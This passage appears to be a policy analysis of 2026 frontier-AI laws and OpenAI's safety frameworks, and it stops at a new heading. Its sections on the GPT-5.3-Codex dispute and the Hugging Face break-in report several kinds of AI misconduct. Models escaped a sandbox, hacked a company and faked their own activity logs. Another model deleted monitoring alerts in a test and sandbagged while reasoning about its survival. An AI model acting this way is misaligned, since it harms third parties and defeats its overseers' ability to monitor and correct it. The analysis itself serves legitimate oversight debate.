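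Brookings mentions a worry that companies will deliberately stay just below 10^26 operations. A company that stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 breaks no rule, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether it stopped to avoid a report or because more training was not worth the money. Avoiding the report seems a weak motive for a company that already publishes system cards, since a system card can serve as its transparency report. The motive would be stronger for a company that wanted to keep its test results private.

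### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was quite different from SB 53 when the legislature passed it in June 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute, whatever their revenue, and prohibited them from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

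Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the original act also treated a smaller model as a frontier model if its developer had used a frontier model or its output to train it (distillation) and had spent more than $5 million on compute to do so. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million would pay for about 7 × 10^24 operations, so a distilled model could have been covered with less than a tenth of the compute that any other model needed.

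Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the compute-spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

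The Assembly's version of the amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), removed the distillation clause. It repealed the original article and replaced it with one that uses California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. Distilled models now count only if their own training takes more than 10^26 operations. New York also copied the phrase "substantially modified" without defining it, and kept California's unclear wording on whether the law covers a company that fine-tunes another company's model.

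Unlike California, New York will have a new office in its Department of Financial Services that administers the act and can make rules to implement it. The office could clarify unclear terms with those rules, and it can consider requiring companies to publish or report more. It probably could not change the 10^26 figure without the legislature, because the figure is in the act itself.

The second tool is a register of large frontier developers. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so the public will know which companies accept that they are large frontier developers. Such a list would have settled part of the disagreement between Brookings and Carnegie. The statement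 does not have to list a company's frontier models or their training compute, but the office can ask for more information.

### Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of every large frontier developer. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

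The table compares the three laws. Some of the Illinois details come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the bill that predates its final passage.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations, including post-training | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
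| Access that is not deployment | Mainly for development or evaluation | Same | Mainly for research, development or evaluation |
| Companies must file a disclosure statement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

Adding research to the exceptions makes it easier to give outsiders access to a model without a report. This helps academics who study its safety before release, but it also lets companies claim research as the purpose of a limited preview.

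The Illinois bill's definition of a frontier developer also left out California's phrase about the computing power that "the person has used", and referred only to training a frontier model with computing power that meets the threshold. Since the threshold includes the original training run, a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model would find it harder to argue that only its own compute counts. Nothing suggests that lawmakers intended this difference, and a court might give it little weight.

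The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate. It does not have to test the models or judge whether they are safe. Under the bill, the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and any other material it reasonably needs. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

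An auditor could help with the verification problem. To confirm that a company has published every transparency report it owed, the auditor needs to know which of the company's models are above 10^26 operations, and the training records that would show this are confidential. But only large frontier developers have to hire an auditor, so the audits will not cover a company that denies ever having trained a frontier model.

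## The GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra complaints

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law sets no capability threshold itself, but this requirement makes the thresholds in a company's framework legally binding. In 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law.

### From company promise to legal duty

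Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked only its reputation. SB 53 added financial penalties. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and in good faith. The state can enforce these rules without setting its own limit on model capability.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thinks this requires very little of companies. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), he describes it as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it, and change it when necessary instead of violating it.

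Enforcement therefore depends on how specific the company's promises are, because a company can be penalized for breaking a promise, and vague promises are hard to break.

### High and Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels in each of three areas. The table paraphrases them.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological one without human help |
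| Cyberattacks | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a good mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

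Before deploying any model that the framework covers, OpenAI compiles the test results in a Capabilities Report and sends it to the Safety Advisory Group. A model at High also needs a Safeguards Report, which sets out how severe harm could come about, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. A model at Critical needs safeguards even during development. The framework doesn't specify which safeguards would be good enough at that level, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had worked that out.

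Both reports are internal. For "major deployments", OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each area and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is above the High threshold, OpenAI also describes the safeguards. It can redact or summarize any of this.

Under the framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the damage costs hundreds of billions of dollars. That is far above SB 53's minimum for catastrophic risk, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under the law without posing a risk of severe harm under the framework.

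### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less cautious on X, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported.

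OpenAI based the decision on three kinds of test: solving professional hacking puzzles, exploiting known types of flaws in web applications (CVE-Bench), and carrying out complete attacks on simulated networks (Cyber Range). OpenAI considers good results on all three necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because the simulated networks lack active defenders. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. The table compares it with the previous Codex model. The last three rows come from Irregular, an outside security lab.

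| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range scenarios solved | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Network attack simulation | 68% | 86% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 52% | 53% |

Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex on a harder set of multistage attacks, and the model solved none of them. The evidence was mixed, so treating the model as High was a cautious choice. That choice also made relevant a line in the framework that OpenAI had never had to apply.

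### The disputed clause

For models at High in cybersecurity, the framework requires protections "against misalignment" that meet the High standard "for large-scale internal deployment", and it cites Appendix C.2 for examples. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging their work. If such a model is also good at hacking, it might disable the systems that contain and monitor it.

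The Midas Project read the line literally. It argued that because OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the company had to put these safeguards in place before deployment, and that it did not appear to have done so.

OpenAI had already written in a note in the system card that it had recently realized the wording was ambiguous. It said it meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

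The framework offers some support for this. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column, where OpenAI describes how a model with long-range autonomy could bypass its monitoring. That is the only risk in the row that involves a misaligned model, so it is reasonable to think the safeguard was meant for that situation. The April 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published long before the dispute, concluded that High cyber capability "probably" triggers the misalignment safeguards.

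Two other passages support the Midas Project's reading. In a separate table, the framework already calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model with long-range autonomy is High or Critical in any area, so the cybersecurity line would add little if it applied only to models with that autonomy. Appendix C.2, which the cybersecurity line cites, lists a lack of autonomy as one argument OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. This suggests that a lack of autonomy can help OpenAI meet the requirement but does not exempt a model from it.

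The Midas Project's reading fits the whole document better, although OpenAI's is not absurd. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, went further and wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and used proxies, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure, since an earlier, weaker model had already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

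Some evidence in the system card also suggests autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. In one Cyber Range scenario, the model set off alerts, found a key in a log file, used it to get into the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. Tampering with a monitor is one of the abilities the disputed clause is about, although it wasn't misalignment here, because OpenAI had told the model to attack a simulated network. The model solved none of Irregular's hardest tests, which is evidence against autonomy.

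OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards on either reading of the clause.

OpenAI probably did not have these safeguards. It monitored its staff's use of Codex only after the fact, and wrote that this did not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. OpenAI could instead have argued that the model behaved well. Its monitoring suggested this, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found low rates of covert deception. But Apollo also found that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose, in some cases after reasoning about "optimizing for survival".

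On the better reading of its framework, OpenAI probably broke a promise that SB 53 required it to keep. OpenAI doesn't seem to have been trying to avoid documentation, since critics took much of their evidence from its own system card. But it could have amended the framework before the release, as SB 53 allows. Instead, it explained on release day what it had meant. It promised to clarify the wording in a later version, but was still using the April 2025 version at the start of September.

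The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

### Critical

The argument about autonomy came up again after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Johnston said the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the misalignment safeguards were now.

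He and Calvin also thought the models appeared to have reached Critical, which would have required OpenAI to halt their development until it set a standard for safeguards. Johnston acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute. The definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and the models might not have shown they could find the most severe kind, such as a flaw that gives control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical.

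OpenAI did rate its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity. According to the commentator Goryachev, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI paused internal work that fell short of a stricter security standard, moved the model into isolated test environments, and added monitoring that could interrupt dangerous behavior. These measures are substantial, but the published framework still did not specify what a Critical rating required, so outsiders had no standard to check them against.

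### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's September 2026 complaint was about the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May as its official framework under SB 53. The document covers four risk categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes risk tiers from one to three for most of them.

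OpenAI had since released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them in any category, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project counted this as at least three violations. If a court counted one violation per release, at up to $1 million each, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

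OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control.

The two frameworks overlap a good deal:

| Risk | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
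|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical | Tiers 2 and 3, in nearly the same words |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical | Tiers 2 and 3, in nearly the same words |
| AI self-improvement | High and Critical | Part of loss of control |
| Deceiving or evading human overseers | Topics for research, with no levels | Part of loss of control, with tiers that "remain exploratory" |
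| Harmful manipulation | Not covered | Covered, but with no tiers defined |

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, mostly just the tier labels are missing. Anyone who knows that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, for example, can work out that it belongs in tier 3. OpenAI has not defined any tiers for harmful manipulation, so it had none to publish.

OpenAI also promised less than the complaint suggests. It uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", documents the results of its assessments in a model report, and publishes "details" in system cards or elsewhere. None of this clearly commits it to publishing a tier for every model.

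The complaint is much stronger on loss of control. OpenAI states without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from this risk. SB 53 requires summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, and those risks include a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI therefore owed the public a summary if it assessed loss of control for GPT-5.6 and Astra, and departed from its framework if it did not. A system card could meet this requirement under another heading, since the GPT-5.3-Codex card reported Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage in a section on sandbagging. But Forlini found no section in the newer cards that corresponded to loss of control.

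The Frontier Governance Framework covers only models above the legal thresholds for training compute, so OpenAI could still have a defense if one of these models was below them. OpenAI did not raise this defense in its reply to Forlini.

OpenAI's new official framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, does not contain the line on misalignment disputed in February, so that promise may no longer be enforceable under SB 53. The state could argue that it still is enforceable, because OpenAI writes that its two frameworks together describe its practices.

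California is not publicly known to have acted under SB 53 on either complaint. In late September it subpoenaed OpenAI over the hacking incidents and said it was monitoring compliance across the industry, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state's November lawsuit accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, but the caption of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and nuisance law, not SB 53.

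### Who applies the threshold

OpenAI controls every step in applying its thresholds. It chooses the tests and sets the passing score. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, but OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision, and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI also explains what it meant when the wording is unclear.

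Small choices in the tests can matter a great deal. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model's operations were not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI uses for consistency, the two Codex models differed by three percentage points. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap was about three attempts out of 102.

The best argument for leaving this to OpenAI is that no one else is ready to do it. The company can test versions of a model that don't refuse dangerous requests, and it sees how its own staff use a model before release. It can replace tests quickly when they become too easy, as it has done repeatedly in cybersecurity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, points out that there are no agreed metrics for loss of control and no certified assessors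 to apply them. A legislature that set a threshold for long-range autonomy today would have the same trouble measuring autonomy as OpenAI did. A legal threshold might also require proof that a model was dangerous, whereas OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without such proof.

The objection is that the company has a commercial interest in the answer. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025), a study done before SB 53 took effect, concluded that the framework did not ensure any particular safety practice. SB 53 makes the promises enforceable but cannot make them stronger. It may even encourage weaker ones, because a company that promises less has fewer promises to break. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI was to "require" misalignment safeguards. In the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet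 its legal duties, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations. The difference may reflect how little anyone knows about measuring these risks, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI chose the wording to avoid liability.

OpenAI does not claim that the arrangement is sufficient. Its proposal for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, says the world needs more than "voluntary commitments, individual company policies, and isolated regulatory interventions".

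California could let companies choose their tests without also letting them decide what their promises mean. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to fix the misalignment clause before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The rule would be much less effective for a promise to take "appropriate" measures, because a company can argue it has kept that promise after doing very little.

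## The Hugging Face break-in and California's reporting threshold

In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model that OpenAI never released. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

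California officials later said that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the incident to them, but they did not clearly explain why. California could close the gap by lowering its compute threshold if the models had too little training compute to count as frontier models, but not if the incident did too little harm to require a report.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. They generally have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The law defines four kinds of such incident.

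| Incident | What else the law requires | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (its parameters) without authorization | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No |
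| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | "Materially increased catastrophic risk", outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception | Disputed |

Soon after the break-in, the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined these categories in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They ruled out the first three because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. They were unsure whether the fourth applied and considered each of its conditions separately.

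The models had evaded OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. They might also have been using every available means to finish the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide their actions. Evidence that they had came in August, when an investigation by the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

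The condition about evaluations probably does not exclude the incident. The exclusion covers only deception that an evaluation was designed to produce. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that it was meant to elicit an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

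Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet. Almost any gain in capability raises that risk a little, and this incident was far from mass injury. However, the law requires only increased risk, so the lack of injuries doesn't settle the question. If the models had reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, as Johnston of the Midas Project argued, it would be hard to deny that they had demonstrated a materially higher risk. The evidence from August makes the fourth category a closer call than it was in July.

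The definition is also hard to apply in practice. A company may need a long investigation to find out whether a model deceived it or became more dangerous, and Arnold and Llerena point out that incident reports are supposed to produce this kind of information. Until it finds out, the company decides for itself whether it has anything to report. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws will have the same problem when they take effect in January 2027.

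### Compute or harm

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state had received any reports under SB 53, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Jonathan Snow, who runs the Homeland Security Division at the state's Office of Emergency Services, replied that, as she had mentioned earlier, OpenAI "did not meet the threshold".

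Bauer-Kahan had said it was no secret that no company met the law's thresholds when it passed, which sounds like a reference to compute. She had also criticized the harm test of 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. After Snow answered, she listed tests of compute, spending and harm. He did not say which one he meant, only that his office was still evaluating the thresholds.

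Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has attributed the gap to the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Kyla Guru, an Anthropic employee, had raised the same issue at the hearing, asking whether California should lower the amount of training that makes a model a frontier model, since less capable models were also doing dangerous things. One of these less capable models had been involved in Anthropic's recent incidents, in which Claude models got into the systems of three organizations during tests.

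Most of the other evidence suggests that the deciding factor was harm, not the size of the model. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies, which concerns the type of incident rather than the model. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the legislature's background paper for the hearing, describes reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and leaves out the deception category. OpenAI has also published a framework to comply with SB 53, which would be odd if it thought it had never trained a frontier model.

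These documents do not make clear what Snow meant, but compute cannot be the whole explanation. Even if both models had used far more than 10^26 operations, the break-in would still not have fit the three categories that require harm. Compute could determine whether the break-in was reportable only under the deception category, which also applies only to frontier models. The two models' training compute is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether either was above the threshold.

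Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would therefore not clearly have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Removing the harm requirements would have required a report, as long as at least one of the models involved was above 10^26.

### The same facts under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty, which is to report relevant information "without undue delay", and notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The website Agent Liability EU lists the harms that make an incident serious:

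- death or serious damage to health;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious damage to property or the environment.

An incident counts even if it causes the harm only indirectly. The threshold is much lower than California's, because serious property damage could be far less than a billion dollars. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The deadline for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment is 15 days.

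In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office of the break-in. The duty to report already applied in July, but the European Commission could not enforce it until August 2.

In May, OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki, and OpenAI later reported it to the EU. TNW could not tell which obligation the report came under, since nobody had stolen anything or shown any measurable harm. EU law doesn't set an obvious deadline either for reporting a model that behaves in ways its developer never intended but does no concrete damage.

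The other possible gap concerns unreleased models. TNW points out that the duties for systemic-risk models apply once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never released. The Act also excludes models still in research and development. OpenAI could cite either provision to argue that it owed no report on that model. The case for a mandatory report is much stronger because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly released, also took part.

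Even then, the European Commission could argue that the research model came from the same pretraining run as a model already on the market, and so legally counted as that model. This argument would not apply to a model from a new pretraining run, and a company's most capable prototype will often be such a model. Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI's research model came from a new run.

| | California | European Union |
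|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 |
| Harm needed | Death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, except for some deception | Serious harm of several kinds, including to property |
| Unreleased models | Covered | Disputed |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |

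California's rule is broader on unreleased models, since its definition of an incident does not depend on deployment, while the EU's is broader on harm. A prototype that breaks into another company's systems but injures nobody could fall outside both rules.

### Documents for models that stay inside the company

Neither system would have given the public a safety report on OpenAI's research model. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, and the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers send the state are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish the assessments, as Senator Scott Wiener told legislators in a hearing recorded by CalMatters.

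SB 53 also doesn't define internal use. Staff who write code with an unreleased model are clearly using it, but a company could argue that testing a prototype's hacking skills is evaluation rather than use. That reading would exclude the tests in which a developer is most likely to switch off safeguards, as OpenAI did in this one.

Arnold and Llerena also argue that rules of this type can give companies a reason to do less risk assessment, because companies have to report only when they have done an assessment and no law sets how thorough it must be. They recommend minimum requirements and regular reports on internal models. Regular reports would also avoid the rush to finish an assessment before a release date.

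They would base the duty to report an incident on how much the report would teach the government or the public about the risks. Unexpected behavior, signs of advanced hacking ability and security failures could all qualify even if no one was hurt. A company could send a simple notice first and the details later. Because a brief notice takes little work, they think this duty can cover many more incidents than a more demanding one could. A company might still struggle to tell which of its thousands of odd test results are surprising enough to report, so they also want an agency with the power to refine the definition of a reportable incident.

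### Wiener's criticism and OpenAI's proposal

Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong, though he did not consider the work finished. By September he was arguing that Governor Newsom had been wrong to veto Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

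SB 1047 would have required more of OpenAI, including annual outside audits, but its main compute threshold was also 10^26 operations. If McCandlish is right and OpenAI's models were below the threshold, SB 1047 might not have covered them either.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was the first major AI lab to call for amendments. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

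This wording would fit the Hugging Face break-in well. The intruding models accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and the definition does not require anyone to be injured. The word "could" would also bring in some near misses. The hijacked wiki might not qualify, because no confidential information seems to have been at stake, and a model that escapes its test environment but does nothing to a third party might not qualify either. The proposal would also keep the 10^26 threshold, so it would not cover the weaker models that Guru described.

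Quiroz-Gutierrez reported a suspicion that OpenAI's request would help it keep its lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the extra security. OpenAI described its new safeguards as costly and said they had delayed its research. Limiting the new duties to large frontier developers, as SB 53 already does with its heavier duties, would exempt most small companies. California does not appear to have passed any such amendment.

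### What voluntary disclosure left out

At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary accounts of their recent incidents were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would have produced. She had a point. Arnold and Llerena found that a mandatory report needs little more than the date and a brief summary, and KQED notes that it goes to the state, not the public.

However, a company that discloses voluntarily can limit what outsiders examine. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate the break-in, but Mission Local reports that their investigation covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

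California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators, according to Xinhua. It also accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and misleading the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the lawsuit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

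The lawsuit rests on two much older areas of law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with a community's shared rights. The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, restitution, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law from each of two OpenAI entities. Penalties for 200 violations by each entity would total $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

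SB 53 could still play a part in the case even though the complaint's caption does not cite it, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. The state's choice of laws therefore does not prove that it considers SB 53 inapplicable. But the state can also win without SB 53. Neither the Unfair Competition Law nor nuisance law has a compute threshold or a minimum number of deaths, so California would not have to prove how much compute OpenAI used to train the models.

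## US government access to models before release

California, New York and Illinois use a published number, 10^26 operations, to decide which models their laws cover. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use a classified test of hacking ability instead. The order lets the government examine a new model before its release if the developer agrees, but it doesn't require anyone to publish a safety report.

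### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, the process began in April, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking.

The order applies to "covered frontier models" but does not define the term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, points out. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), also has no compute threshold, unlike the 2023 order that Trump revoked. Instead, it gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency,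 which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, makes this determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity.

The order's criterion is a capability threshold that officials set in secret, and it covers only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although it could reach High in OpenAI's framework.

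The officials also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

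The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The law firm King & Spalding, in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, instead describes them as coming before public release. A draft had allowed 90 days, but companies objected that this would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to sue if a review ran past 30 days.

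The Congressional Research Service says companies may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and adversarial testing, in addition to giving the government access to the models themselves. It also warns that the framework could miss risky models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

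The government's first major intervention came before the framework existed. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

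Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), which the nonprofit filed in its lawsuit for records about the framework. The filing also says the department had never before used this authority to control access to a model. Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers to make sure it complied.

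The government cited national security. Its letter gave no specific details of the concern, according to an Anthropic statement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (Willison, 2026). It is not publicly clear what information, if any, Anthropic had to hand over to get the models back.

An undisclosed group of "trusted partners" regained access to Mythos 5 first. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Anthropic mentioned no conditions in its brief announcement, which Willison (2026) also quotes.

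### The limited release of GPT-5.6

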